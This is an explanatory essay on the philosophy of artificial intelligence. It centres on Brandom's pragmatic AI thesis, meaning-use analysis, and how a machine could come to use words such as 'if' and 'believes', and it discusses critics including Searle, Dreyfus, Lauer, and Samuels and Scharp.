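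Searle says that human beings are machines that think, and that Martians with a quite different chemistry might think as well. He doesn't restrict thinking to living things. In his view, a thinking machine must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and running a program doesn't provide them, just as running a simulation of photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar. He leaves it to scientists to find out which powers these are. Until they do, we can't use his view to tell whether a given machine has them.

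### Borrowed meanings

If the symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer, we have to explain why they seem to mean something. Searle says the meaning is in the minds of the people who write the program and read the output. Haugeland compares this kind of meaning to that of smoke signals, which stand for something only because people use them that way. Philosophers call it derived meaning and contrast it with the original meaning of a person's own thoughts. This distinction reveals a gap in the classical argument. The first premise requires symbols that mean something to the thinker, but the encoding in the second premise guarantees only that someone who knew the code could read them.

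*Artefacts*, a textbook discussion, gives a good reason to doubt the view that a computer's meanings must be derived simply because human beings made it for their own purposes. Suppose that chemists synthesised a human being, cell by cell, with the same physiology as anyone else. She would be an artefact, but she would presumably have pains, desires and plans of her own, so where something came from doesn't settle whether its meanings are its own.

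How a thing behaves and how it is organised might settle whether it has opinions of its own. A book does nothing when a reader contradicts it, which is one reason we attribute its opinions to the author. Haugeland imagines a robot that acts on its opinions, defends them against attack and changes them when it meets contrary evidence. He finds it hard to see what more it would need for the opinions to be its own. *Artefacts* is more cautious. A medical program that asks about a symptom can explain which hypothesis it is testing, but its highest goal is to produce the answer the user requested, whereas a doctor may want to relieve suffering. Cameras and motors would bring a machine closer to having its own goals, but *Artefacts* doubts that an account of such a machine would still be purely computational.

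### Jack's kite

Haugeland uses an analogy with wine to distinguish two ways of attacking the computational theory. One critic says that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, however good it tasted. Another says that nobody will ever make coal tar taste like wine. Searle is a critic of the first kind, because he grants that the machine could give perfect answers. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, was the best-known critic of the second kind. He argued that machines following explicit rules would not behave intelligently in everyday life, because much of what people know is practical skill that nobody can write down as rules.

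Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, describes a story in which Janet plans to give Jack a kite. If he already has one, he will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A programmer might try to supply this knowledge with the rule that people don't want more than one thing of the same kind. But people do want more than one dollar bill, marble or cookie. These exceptions have exceptions too. A person may have too many marbles to want another, or may not want a second cookie if the cookies are gigantic, unless that person is a cookie monster. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense. If Dreyfus is right, adding facts won't solve the problem, because a machine would also have to know when each fact matters.

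Part of this objection is easy to answer. Haugeland notes that a machine can follow a rule of thumb without error even though the rule sometimes gives bad results, so a program doesn't need rules without exceptions. The harder problem is deciding when to drop a rule of thumb. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do the job as evidence that none could. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the problem is impossible to solve, but it doesn't provide the missing algorithm.

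Frank Rosenblatt took another approach in the 1950s. He thought intelligent behaviour would be hard to specify in rules, so researchers should instead build networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that could learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how he trained such a network to sort patterns, and how his approach had lost nearly all its support by 1970. Today's language models are networks trained on text, and they can deal with stories like Jack's although nobody has given them rules about presents. The computer that runs such a network still follows rules exactly, but these are rules for arithmetic, not rules about kites. An automaton might therefore reason about kites without containing the sort of symbols and rules that Newell and Simon had in mind.

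Brandom thinks that the long dispute over symbols has hidden a more general question about algorithms. Defenders of AI-functionalism based it on the computational theory, so critics attacked that theory, Searle for its account of meaning and Dreyfus for its reliance on explicit rules. But Brandom is interested in automata because they can combine simple abilities into complex ones, and these abilities don't have to involve symbols. Riding a bicycle doesn't, yet we can ask whether it consists of simpler abilities that an algorithm could put together, and the answer would matter to anyone teaching a child to ride. We can ask the same about talking, which does involve symbols, without assuming that a speaker also manipulates symbols internally.

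This change of question helps more against Dreyfus than against Searle. A practical skill that nobody can state as a rule could be one of the simple abilities the algorithm starts with. But the man in Searle's room already uses an algorithm to combine simple abilities, such as matching shapes, and Searle would say that no such combination amounts to talking. Brandom can disagree because he accepts Turing's test. In his view, if abilities that don't involve language could combine to produce unlimited conversation, the result would be a speaker, but it remains uncertain whether they could.

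## Building talk out of abilities that are not talk

To ask whether abilities that are not talk could combine into talk, we need a clear sense in which one ability is enough for another, or enough for using a word. Brandom's meaning-use analysis provides one. It starts by distinguishing what a speaker says from her act of saying it. In *Reasoning and Representing* (2025), he illustrates this with the claim that cats are mammals. Anyone else can say the same thing, but her saying it is something she does on one occasion. A vocabulary lets people say things, while practices and abilities belong with what people do, including what they do when they use a vocabulary.

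Doing and saying can then be related in three ways, which the word "dozen" illustrates:

- Doing something can be enough for using a vocabulary. Suppose a shopkeeper says "a dozen" of exactly those collections that she would count to twelve, and expects twelve eggs when a supplier writes "a dozen eggs". She is using the word "dozen".
- A vocabulary can be enough for describing what someone does. The description of the shopkeeper uses words for counting and for eggs, and it mentions "dozen" only inside quotation marks.
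- One ability can be enough for another. Anyone who can count things and set them aside can already do everything it takes to count out twelve eggs.

Brandom calls these PV-sufficiency, VP-sufficiency and PP-sufficiency respectively, where P stands for practices or abilities and V for vocabularies. The order of the letters shows the direction, so in PV-sufficiency a practice is enough for a vocabulary.

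Such claims are easy to make trivially true. If someone asks what a person must do to use the word "red", we could reply that she must use it to mean red. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how a word comes to mean red. What we learn from a description of a practice therefore depends on which words we allow in it.

### Describing a strong vocabulary in a weaker one

A pragmatic metavocabulary is a vocabulary for saying what people must do to use another vocabulary. It doesn't have to contain translations of anything in that other vocabulary. The word "now" is an example. A woman who knows that her train leaves at 12.05 may go on drinking her coffee until she realises that it is leaving now. In the 1970s John Perry, David Lewis and others used such cases to argue that no expression for a clock time means the same as "now". Yet the rules for using the word are simple. A speaker who wants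 to claim at time t that something is happening at t may say that it is happening "now", and saying so at t commits her to its happening at t. People without such a word could still use these rules to describe everything we do with ours.

Brandom is most interested in cases like this, where the describing vocabulary is weaker than the vocabulary whose use it describes. If we needed the word "believes" to describe what people do when they say "believes", only someone who already understood the word could follow the description. A description in weaker terms can't rely on what we wanted to explain. But a vocabulary may be weaker in one respect only. The rules for "now" contain the phrase "wants to claim", so they don't help anyone who is puzzled about wanting or claiming.

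Automaton theory contains a provable case. Some strings consist of a number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s, such as "aabb". A device with a fixed number of states and no other memory cannot tell all such strings from the rest, because it runs out of states while counting a long enough run of "a"s. A device with a stack can, by adding a token for every "a" and removing one for every "b". Yet the simpler device could easily print the instruction "put a token on the stack", although it has no stack. Brandom compares the simpler device to a coach who can tell an athlete exactly what to do without being able to do it.

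AI-functionalism is a claim of the same kind about programming languages. As Brandom points out, we can't make sense of a community that speaks only Fortran. Its members could write instructions for a machine, but they couldn't remark that it was raining. But if some program would make a machine talk, then a programming language is enough to describe what a thing must do to use a far richer language.

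### How an automaton combines abilities

The parity detector and the laughing Santa handled only symbols. Brandom allows an automaton's inputs to be anything a system can tell apart, and its outputs anything it can do. His examples include riding a bicycle and recognising that a remark is witty.

Even an automaton with one state can follow a list of instructions if someone controls its inputs. Suppose a toy truck rolls forward a metre at a whistle and turns left at a clap. A child can send it round a square by alternating four whistles with four claps. But the truck will carry on through the list even if it runs into a chair leg.

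An automaton with several states can respond to the result of what it has just done. A builder driving in a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, and keeps striking and checking until it is. His abilities to see whether the nail is flush and to strike it combine into a third ability because what he sees determines what he does next. Brandom finds such cycles in building a house and in a predator's stalking of its prey, which requires no symbols. States also serve as memory. If the builder gives up on a nail after ten blows, he must be in a different state after the ninth blow than after the first, even if the nail looks the same.

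Brandom makes some strong assumptions about how freely a system can connect its abilities. He assumes that anything a system can recognise could trigger anything it can do, which he calls response substitution. He also assumes that the system can hold any compatible set of these connections at once, as a single state, and that any input could move it from any state to any other. No real creature is this flexible. Brandom responds with delight to a kitten's antics and can recognise a disgusting smell, but he doesn't claim that anybody could train him to respond to the smell with delight. He treats such limits as facts about a creature's psychology that don't affect whether its abilities are enough in principle.

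A chimpanzee might have every simple ability that speech requires and still never speak, because it couldn't connect those abilities in the right way. Its silence wouldn't show that speech can't be built from them.

### Dividing 156 by 12

Brandom's standard example of algorithmic elaboration is long division, which he says people can put together from multiplication and subtraction. To see what this involves, take 156 ÷ 12:

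1. Copy the first digit of 156. This is the working number.
2. Multiply 12 by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the product is larger than the working number. Write the last multiplier that was not too large as the next digit of the answer. If even 12 × 1 is too large, write 0.
3. Subtract 12 times that digit from the working number.
4. If 156 has a digit left, copy it after the remainder to make a new working number, and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

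| Working number | Products tried | Digit written | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 12, 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 36 | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 3 | 0 |

The answer is 013, or 13, with nothing left over.

Nobody could do this with multiplication and subtraction alone. In one lecture Brandom adds the ability to write down the results, but the procedure takes several others too. A person must be able to:

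- recognise digits and copy them into the right place;
- find the next unused digit of 156, and notice when there are none left;
- go through the multipliers in order;
- compare two numbers and tell which is larger;
- remember the last multiplier that was not too large while trying the next one;
- keep track of which step comes next.

The automaton supplies the last of these abilities, since its states serve to keep track of steps. We could shorten the list a little further. For instance, someone could compare 48 with 36 by trying to subtract 48 from 36 and finding that she can't. But she would then need to be able to notice that a subtraction had failed.

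A substantive decomposition breaks an ability into simpler ones, each of which one could have without having the original ability. Long division can be decomposed this way, even with the longer list of simpler abilities, because children can multiply, compare numbers and copy digits before they learn to divide.

The example would be spoiled if the list included an ability to divide. Many people learned at school to begin by asking how many twelves there are in 36, and a pupil who can answer at a glance is already dividing. If we listed her ability in place of the repeated multiplications, the procedure would still yield 13, and her written work might look no different. But we would have explained only how someone who can divide small numbers can divide large ones. Since a decomposition can have this flaw and still give the right results, we have to ask of each ability on the list whether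 someone could have it without the ability we set out to explain. In an account of talk, we would have to ask the same about "gives a sensible answer" and "notices that a remark is beside the point".

Some abilities may have no substantive decomposition. Brandom thinks that playing the piano may have one, since a person can learn to press each key and to adjust the intervals between presses. He thinks that wiggling a finger probably doesn't, because we don't do it by doing something else. We can work out by reasoning alone whether an algorithm would lead from one well-defined set of abilities to another, as we just did for division. But we have to observe creatures to find out which abilities they have, and whether they can have one without another.

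### Pragmatic AI

Brandom can now state AI-functionalism without mentioning symbols in the head. According to the version he calls pragmatic AI, there is a set of abilities that meets two conditions:

1. An algorithm could elaborate the set into an autonomous discursive practice.
2. Each ability in the set could belong to something that has no autonomous discursive practice.

Without condition 2, the thesis would be trivially true. We could take the ability to hold a conversation in English as the only member of the set and let the algorithm be "use that ability". People can converse in English, so the set exists. A more elaborate version of the same trick is a machine that sorts questions by subject, forwards each to a human expert and prints the reply. The program might be long and full of branches, but the experts would write all the answers.

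Condition 2 applies to the abilities one at a time. It doesn't require that something unable to talk could have them all and combine them as the algorithm specifies. If condition 1 holds, anything that had them all and could combine them this way would be able to talk. Similarly, a child can have any one of the abilities listed for long division without being able to do it, but a child who had them all and could combine them would be able to.

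In a paper that opens Amoretti, Penco and Pitto's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Bob Brandom's Recent Philosophy of Language* (2009), Brandom uses pigeons to show which abilities qualify. Pigeons can respond reliably to green things, so a designer may include that ability in the set. But a pigeon lacks the concept of green, just as the parrot that squawks "That's red" lacks the concept of red. Even a colour-blind speaker has these concepts. The designer may include a grasp of a concept in the set only if something that couldn't talk might also have it. Otherwise the algorithm has to produce it.

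Pragmatic AI concerns some autonomous discursive practice, which need not be a language that people speak. It would be true if a machine could make claims and give reasons in a very limited language, even by methods quite unlike ours, so it is not a theory of how human beings talk.

The thesis is bold in another respect. In *Computational Aspects of Autonomous Discursive Practices*, Giovagnoli concludes that Brandom's analysis leads to a form of weak AI, which is usually understood as the view that computers can help us study minds without having minds themselves. That label fits Brandom's doubts about whether an algorithm could produce everything that talking requires, but it doesn't fit pragmatic AI, because a machine that met the two conditions would be talking, and Brandom would say that it was therefore thinking.

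### What a refutation would have to find

To refute pragmatic AI, a critic must find an ability that only speakers can have and that no algorithm could assemble from the abilities of things that don't speak. Telling red things from green ones may be an ability that no algorithm can assemble for human beings, but animals that can't talk have it too, so the designer can include it in the set of abilities the algorithm starts with. Finding an ability that only speakers have isn't enough either, because the algorithm is meant to produce abilities of that sort.

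Every autonomous discursive practice must also depend on this ability. Suppose that only speakers could be ironic and that no algorithm could build irony out of other abilities. People could presumably still make claims and give reasons without irony, so a machine might talk as they did. Brandom says he has no conclusive argument, but he proposes belief updating as the best candidate, since nobody can make claims without some ability to adjust other beliefs when one changes.

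Dreyfus's objection about unwritten know-how has less force here, since a designer can include a skill in the set of abilities without stating any rule for it. Pragmatic AI is an attempt to explain knowing that something is so, which a person can put into words, in terms of knowing how to do things. Dreyfus accused the classical programme of the reverse, looking for explicit knowledge behind every skill.

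Dreyfus can still reply that someone must be able to specify the algorithm that determines when the machine uses each skill. If good judgement about when to use a skill is itself a skill, the designer could add it to the set. But it is hard to imagine something that can't talk judging when a remark would be relevant. For conversation, the difficulty may only have moved from the individual skills to the way they combine.

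### The theorist and the speaker

Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, think that Brandom faces a problem because ordinary speakers do not know what algorithms they might be following. In his earlier book, *Making It Explicit* (1994), people bring their own commitments into the open when they ask each other for reasons. A man who has been assuming that a colleague is reliable may come to say so, and others can then challenge him. To say so, he must have the words himself. In *Between Saying and Doing*, by contrast, the vocabulary that makes a practice explicit is supposed to specify the algorithms behind it, and only a theorist could be expected to do that.

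The objection builds on one Kevin Scharp made in 2005. Scharp had noticed that even in *Making It Explicit*, the theorist, not the speaker, lists the speaker's commitments. Perini-Santos and Barth allow that the theorist's and the speaker's points of view may coincide for simple inferences. Someone who regularly concludes from "it is raining" that the streets are wet can probably also say that if it is raining, the streets are wet. They find it less clear that speakers can represent the rest of their own practice. Perini-Santos and Barth end up adopting the theorist's point of view because they think no other fits the idea of specifying algorithms.

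This objection has little force against pragmatic AI, which requires that an algorithm exist, not that the speaker be able to state it. A child may divide correctly for years without being able to write out the four steps above, and a pocket calculator divides without ever being able to. In Brandom's comparison, the athlete who performs a feat may be unable to describe it, though the coach can describe it without being able to perform it. If speakers had to know the algorithm before they could talk, Dreyfus's complaint about explicit rules would apply again.

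Perini-Santos and Barth also connect the two points of view more closely than Brandom does. On their reading, the ability to use a pragmatic metavocabulary always comes from rearranging the algorithms of the practice it describes. Brandom doesn't require this in general. The laughing Santa's table can be written out as a string of letters and numerals that another machine could read and write, but Brandom doesn't suggest that we could build that machine out of the Santa's abilities. He makes the stronger claim only for certain vocabularies, including logical words such as "if", whose use he thinks speakers could develop from the abilities they need to talk at all.

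Perini-Santos and Barth infer that Brandom needs computational models that respect human biology and psychology, since he is describing human practices. A theory of how people talk would need such models, but pragmatic AI lets a designer use any algorithm that works, including one that no brain could run.

The objection has more force for intentional vocabulary. A programmer might read a program listing that describes everything a machine does when it makes claims, but it wouldn't follow that the machine could say that anyone, itself included, believes it is raining. People say such things in conversation without knowing anything about the algorithms that might underlie it. To use "believes" as they do, an automaton must be able to get the word from abilities it exercises as a speaker.

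## How a speaker could come to say "she believes that"

Suppose a machine can already make claims and draw conclusions from them. It can say that it is raining and infer that the streets are wet, but it has no word for believing. To explain how it could acquire one, Brandom starts with an easier word, "if".

### Learning to say "if"

On Brandom's account, every speaker treats some inferences as good and others as bad. Our machine accepts the step from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet", and it rejects the step from "It is raining" to "It is Tuesday". Brandom gives a rough recipe for teaching such a system to use sentences of the form "if p then q":

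1. The machine asserts "if p then q" in just those cases in which it would accept the inference from p to q.
2. When it asserts "if p then q", it treats the inference from p to q as good. For instance, if it is ready to assert p, it is also ready to assert q.

Neither part requires a new basic ability. The machine could already distinguish the inferences it accepts from those it rejects, and it could already assert sentences. The recipe only connects these abilities in new ways, by response substitution. The machine can use "if" properly even when it sorts inferences incorrectly. A machine that accepted the inference from "it is raining" to "it is Tuesday" would say "if it is raining, it is Tuesday", which is false but uses "if" properly.

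With the first part alone, the machine would resemble the parrot that squawks "That's red". It would produce conditionals on the right occasions but draw no conclusions from them. The second part lets it pick up inferences from conversation. For example, a bridge keeper might tell it that if the siren sounds, the bridge is closed. Once the machine comes to assert this too, it will conclude from the siren that the bridge is closed.

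The machine can now state as a conditional an inference it could previously only make, and other speakers can deny the conditional or ask for a reason to accept it. This is why Brandom says that "if" makes inference explicit. The conditional "If it is raining, the streets are wet" is still about rain and streets, not about inferring. To say that somebody may or must draw the conclusion, a speaker needs further words, such as "may" and "must".

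Kibble (2020), in *From Discursive Practice to Logic*, objects that Brandom underestimates the role of context, and proposes to derive conditionals from cooperative dialogue in which speakers also tell one another what to do. Context does matter, since the inference from rain to wet streets fails if the street has a roof. But like Brandom, Kibble starts from a language without "if" and shows how to add it, so he disputes which abilities speakers must start with rather than whether "if" can come from simpler ones.

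Brandom calls a vocabulary like this LX, because speakers can elaborate it from a practice and it is explicative of that same practice. More exactly, a new vocabulary is LX for an old one if there is some practice such that:

- nobody could use the old vocabulary without engaging in that practice;
- an algorithm could elaborate the practice into everything one needs to do to use the new vocabulary;
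- the new vocabulary lets speakers specify, or make explicit, the practice it came from.

A vocabulary is universally LX if it stands in this relation to every language that people could speak without speaking any other. Brandom thinks "if" qualifies because nobody could talk without inferring. He thinks "not" qualifies too, because every speaker treats some claims as ruling out others. For example, the claim that a patch is red all over rules out the claim that it is blue.

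### Keeping score

For belief reports, the relevant practice is keeping track of what other people have said and what follows from it, which Brandom calls scorekeeping in *Making It Explicit*. A claim commits the speaker to whatever follows from it and makes her responsible for defending it if someone challenges her. Brandom writes elsewhere that understanding her means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Each participant keeps such a score for everyone in the conversation, including herself.

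A scorekeeper attributes a commitment when she enters it on someone's score, and undertakes it when she takes it on herself. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom uses the difference between these two attitudes to explain what it is to credit someone with knowledge. The scorekeeper attributes a commitment to the other person, attributes an entitlement to it, and undertakes the same commitment herself. These steps correspond, in order, to the traditional requirements that knowledge be believed, justified and true.

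People can also be committed to more than they realise. A woman who says that Kant revered Hamann, and that Hamann was the Magus of the North, is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if she has never thought of it. She acknowledges the first two commitments and has undertaken the third without acknowledging it. Brandom thinks we use "believes" sometimes for what people would admit to believing and sometimes for whatever follows from it.

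A machine could keep score without a word for belief. Its scores would affect whom it asked for reasons and whose claims it relied on. To give it the word, we could follow the recipe for "if". First, it says "Ann believes that p" when it has entered p on Ann's score as something she acknowledges. Second, when it accepts the sentence "Ann believes that p", perhaps because Bob has told it so, it enters p on Ann's score but doesn't, on that basis, enter p on its own.

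To use "believes", the machine therefore mostly needs abilities that it must have before it acquires the word. A device that kept a single list of accepted sentences, and added whatever anyone told it, would have nothing to report with "Ann believes that". Brandom would say that such a device wasn't making claims at all, since claiming is part of a practice in which speakers hold one another to what they say. Someone who thinks a machine could make claims without keeping score should count scorekeeping as a further ability it needs before it can use "believes".

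### Ann and the library

Suppose Ann looks across the city, sees smoke pouring from the highest roof and says, "The tallest building is on fire." She takes that building to be the town hall. The machine takes it to be the library, and hasn't yet decided whether to trust her about the fire. Its scores look like this:

| Claim | Ann's score | The machine's own score |
|---|---|---|
| The tallest building is on fire | yes | undecided |
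| The tallest building is the town hall | yes | no |
| The tallest building is the library | no | yes |

Brandom states a rule for each of two kinds of report. He writes the rules with "claims" but means them to cover "believes" too. In the rules, t and t′ are expressions that pick out an object, and F is whatever the speaker says about it.

Under Rule 1, if B acknowledges a commitment to F(t) on A's score, then A may say "B believes that F(t)". Under Rule 2, if A also acknowledges that t = t′, then A may say "B believes of t′ that F(it)", whether or not B would accept that t = t′.

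Here A is the machine, B is Ann, t is "the tallest building", t′ is "the library" and F is "is on fire". The first row of the table and rule 1 give:

> Ann believes that the tallest building is on fire.

The machine's own entry in the third row and rule 2 then give:

> Ann believes of the library that it is on fire.

Philosophers call the first report *de dicto*, because it concerns what Ann would say, and the second *de re*, because it concerns the thing her belief is about. Brandom holds that the machine has reported the same belief in two ways, which differ in who is responsible for the words that pick out the building. Ann is responsible for "the tallest building" in the first report, while the machine is responsible for "the library" in the second. Ann might well object to the second report and say that the library is fine.

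The machine is not entitled to say "Ann believes that the library is on fire", because she would reject that description. It is entitled to say "Ann believes that the town hall is on fire", since that follows from two claims she acknowledges. This explains the peculiarity of belief reports in the earlier example of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. We may exchange one name for another after "that" only if the believer accepts that they name the same thing, while after "of" it's enough that the person making the report accepts it.

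Each kind of report has a different use. If Ann telephones the fire brigade, the machine can use the *de dicto* reports to predict that she will send the brigade to the town hall. If the machine decides that Ann's eyesight is good, it can use the *de re* report to determine where the fire engine should go. In a similar example from Brandom, a shaman says that the liquor from a certain bark prevents malaria. A listener who can say only that the shaman believes this about "that kind of tree" may be unable to assess the claim. Once she can report that he believes of quinine that it prevents malaria, she can test the claim against what else she knows about quinine.

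In everyday speech we don't mark the difference so carefully, and people sometimes exploit this. Brandom imagines a prosecutor who says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney believes no such thing about liars. He believes that the man who has just testified is trustworthy, and it's the prosecutor who thinks that this man is a liar. A machine that kept only one score could not distinguish what the attorney had said from what the prosecutor had added. (Whether language models keep the two apart is a question for experiment.)

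Rule 2 would still apply if Ann had never seen the building and had only heard on the radio that the tallest building was on fire. Some philosophers would deny that she then had a belief about the library in particular, because she would have no special connection to it. Brandom accepts that some belief reports do require such a connection, but he sets them aside as a distraction from the question of what it is for a belief to be about something.

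Rule 1 is also too simple, since people lie. If Ann shouts "Fire!" to clear a queue, she has committed herself to there being a fire, but we wouldn't say that she believed it. Brandom's notion of acknowledging a commitment helps, because it includes relying on a claim in one's own reasoning and action. Ann's score should therefore reflect that she goes on waiting calmly at the counter. But this means that a machine that heard what people said but never saw what they did could often report their claims more reliably than their beliefs.

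The rules allow B to be the machine itself. If the machine keeps its own score the way it keeps Ann's, it can say "I believe that the tallest building is the library". Because a belief report is itself a claim, the machine can also enter one on Bob's score and then say that Bob believes that Ann believes the town hall is on fire.

These two rules can be separated from much of Brandom's philosophy of language, so a philosopher who rejected his views on meaning and scorekeeping could still use the rules to describe what someone must do to report beliefs. Brandom says the basic point doesn't depend on his terminology. In *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, Loeffler (2013) finds that the rules suggest a new answer to Burge's argument about the man with "arthritis" in his thigh, but that this answer isn't available to anyone who also accepts those views.

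### Could people talk without belief words?

The recipe assumes that the machine can make claims before it can report beliefs. Sellars imagined people in roughly this position in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). They talk about public objects, use logical words and can say what each other's utterances mean, but they have no notion of an inner thought. Then a genius called Jones notices that people often behave intelligently in silence. One day a man reasons aloud that it is raining, so he will need his coat, and then takes it. On other days he takes it without a word. Jones suggests that on those days something like the spoken reasoning goes on inside the man, and Jones calls it thinking.

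At first Jones's neighbours apply his theory to one another, using behaviour as evidence. Dick's friends then teach him to say "I am thinking that it is raining" when their evidence supports it. Eventually he learns to say this without observing his own behaviour, and so uses a term from the theory to report his own thoughts.

Roderick Chisholm thought Sellars had reversed the order of explanation between thought and language. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, Chisholm had started from Franz Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality. In letters he and Sellars published in 1958, Chisholm argued that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, while marks and noises would mean nothing if nobody had thoughts. Sellars could agree that thoughts cause speech, since that is Jones's theory. But he held that we understand what it is for a thought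 to be about something by analogy with what it is for words to mean something.

Sellars and Chisholm did agree that sentences with "think" and "believe" could not be translated into descriptions of behaviour, as Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality*. Sellars wrote to Chisholm that saying what a word means belongs to "a unique mode of discourse", which differs from describing empirical facts as much as prescribing and justifying do. Jaroslav Peregrin quotes the letter in the workshop proceedings that Amoretti and colleagues edited.

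Chisholm holds that a machine must have thoughts before its noises can amount to claims, so he would object to the supposition that our machine can already talk. But if it can, his view gives no reason to think that it couldn't learn to use "believes". Sellars's story is less useful to Brandom than it first appears, because it doesn't show that there could be speakers with no intentional vocabulary at all. Jones's neighbours lack "thinks", but they already have "means", which is also intentional vocabulary.

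Brandom nevertheless says in *Making It Explicit* that belief words are an optional layer on top of a language that could exist without them. In a paper in the same proceedings, the philosopher David Lauer denies this. He argues that speakers can make claims about how things are only if they grasp the difference between what someone has really committed herself to and what she merely takes herself to be committed to. A scorekeeper who grasps this difference must be able to attribute attitudes towards commitments as well as commitments. According to Lauer, speakers show this grasp when they correct and revise what they and others have said, which requires them to say who is committed to what. He concludes that a language in which speakers can make claims must include a way to report beliefs.

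The last step is the doubtful one. Suppose Ann has learned that the library is the tallest building, but out of habit she still directs the fire engine to the town hall. A listener can say, "No, the library!" He treats Ann as bound by something she has overlooked, and he needs no word for belief or commitment to do so. Lauer could reply that the listener is only redirecting Ann, and that he corrects what she thinks only when he can say what she got wrong. It's hard to see how to settle this without already deciding how much a speaker must be able to put into words. Small children who say that the dog is wet, but never say what anyone believes about it, look like counterexamples. Lauer might answer that they count as speakers only because the adults around them treat them as speakers.

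Daniel Laurier made a similar argument, and Lauer reports that in reply Brandom came close to giving up the claim that belief words are optional, but added that his general approach would survive. Lauer thinks Brandom takes the problem too lightly. If Lauer is right, introducing belief words doesn't make any conceptual content explicit, because there was none before they were introduced. In another article, however, he defends *Making It Explicit* against charges of reductionism and circularity.

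If Lauer is right, we couldn't first build a machine that speaks and then teach it to say "believes", because it wouldn't be a speaker until it had some such word. But Lauer allows that people might elaborate the use of belief words from more basic practices, as long as we don't call those practices language. Pragmatic AI could accept this, but its algorithm would have to produce claims and belief reports together, from abilities that involve neither.

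### Does "if" make explicit what it comes from?

Samuels and Scharp (2017), in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, attack the model case. They list five conditions that "if" must meet to be universally LX, and grant three of them, at least for the sake of argument. The other two are these:

- Condition 2: being able to infer is enough, in principle, for being able to use conditionals.
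- Condition 4: conditionals are enough to specify the practice of inferring.

They argue that condition 2 is false as it stands. A speaker must be able to assert "if it is raining, the streets are wet" in order to use it, and inferring is not asserting. Brandom could add assertion to the starting abilities, so that inferring and asserting together are enough for using conditionals. But condition 4 would then require conditionals to specify both practices, and they don't specify asserting. Someone who says "if it is raining, the streets are wet" asserts neither that it is raining nor that the streets are wet, and the whole conditional can itself occur unasserted, in a question or a supposition. To make asserting explicit, we would need something like the sign Gottlob Frege put in front of a sentence to show that he was asserting it. So whichever starting abilities we choose, one of the two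 conditions fails.

Samuels and Scharp also complain that "specify" is ambiguous. When Brandom says that we can specify the use of "now" with other words, he means that we can describe it. But "if" doesn't describe inferring, and "not" doesn't describe treating two claims as incompatible. They remark that if making a practice explicit were enough to analyse it, the single word "not" would be a complete analysis of treating two claims as incompatible.

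They make the same argument about modal vocabulary, such as "possible" and "necessary". Brandom derives these words from the ability to tell which further suppositions would spoil an inference. For example, a speaker who infers from a lioness's hunger that nearby prey are in danger must treat some additional facts as affecting the conclusion and others as irrelevant. But this ability alone isn't enough to assert that something is possible. If we add the ability to assert, modal words no longer make explicit all the abilities they are derived from.

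This matters for Brandom's account of intentionality, which joins two practices. Modal words make explicit the practice concerned with the world, in which speakers treat some states of affairs as requiring or excluding others. Normative words, such as "ought", make explicit the practice concerned with the person who thinks about the world, in which speakers hold one another responsible for their claims. The two meet when somebody finds that her commitments are incompatible and sees that she ought to give one up. If modal vocabulary isn't universally LX, Brandom has misdescribed the first practice. Samuels and Scharp suspect that their argument doesn't apply to the normative half of the account, because giving a reason is already a kind of asserting.

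The best reply distinguishes between what a vocabulary comes from and what it makes explicit. Brandom names both abilities, making assertions and sorting inferences, as the starting point of his recipe for "if", so condition 2 holds once we state it properly. In a note to the same lecture, he says that different vocabularies express different aspects of a practice. Logical and modal words make explicit how the contents of claims are related, while normative words make explicit what people do in claiming them. "If" therefore doesn't have to specify assertion, because "is committed to the claim that" can do so.

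This reply requires Brandom to weaken his definition of LX so that a vocabulary need make explicit only part of the practice from which speakers elaborate it. It also doesn't answer the complaint about describing, since "if" still doesn't describe anything a speaker does. Samuels and Scharp concede that the account of intentionality could do without condition 4. They think Brandom wants the condition because he hopes speakers could use logical, modal and normative words to state the theory of how all their words, including these, get their meanings, so that the theory doesn't refute itself. If each vocabulary makes explicit a different part of the practice, as his note suggests, speakers might still be able to state the theory using all of them, though he would have to show that together they leave nothing out.

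Condition 4 matters less to someone building a machine. The machine needs abilities sufficient for using "if" and "believes", but its sentences don't also have to specify those abilities. Belief reports meet the condition more easily than conditionals anyway, because scorekeeping is about assertions from the start, and "Ann believes that the tallest building is on fire" makes explicit what a scorekeeper does in attributing that commitment to her.

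The scorekeeping itself demands more of the machine. Suppose Ann learns that the tallest building is the library. The machine must take "the town hall is on fire" off her score, unless she has some other reason to believe it, and add "the library is on fire". It must leave her opinions about the weather and the price of bread unchanged. But if she also believes that her brother is working in the library, it should predict that she will start running.

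## The argument from updating one's beliefs

The machine has to revise its own commitments, as well as Ann's score, whenever it learns something. Brandom's main argument against pragmatic AI is that no algorithm could build this ability out of abilities that things without language can have. In outline:

1. Nobody can talk without updating, that is, without adjusting some commitments when others change.
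2. To update, a speaker must be able to tell which further considerations bear on an inference and which don't.
3. Language lets speakers describe endlessly many complex properties, and in judging any one inference they must ignore nearly all of them.
4. Only a speaker can attend to most of these properties, and nobody can ignore what she can't attend to.
5. So there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could build the ability to ignore them from the abilities of things that don't speak.

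Brandom offers this argument as a reason for pessimism, not a proof. He accepts that an algorithm could turn the ability to tell what is relevant to what into the ability to update beliefs. But he doubts that anything without language could judge relevance in this way, or that an algorithm could produce that ability from the abilities that things without language do have.

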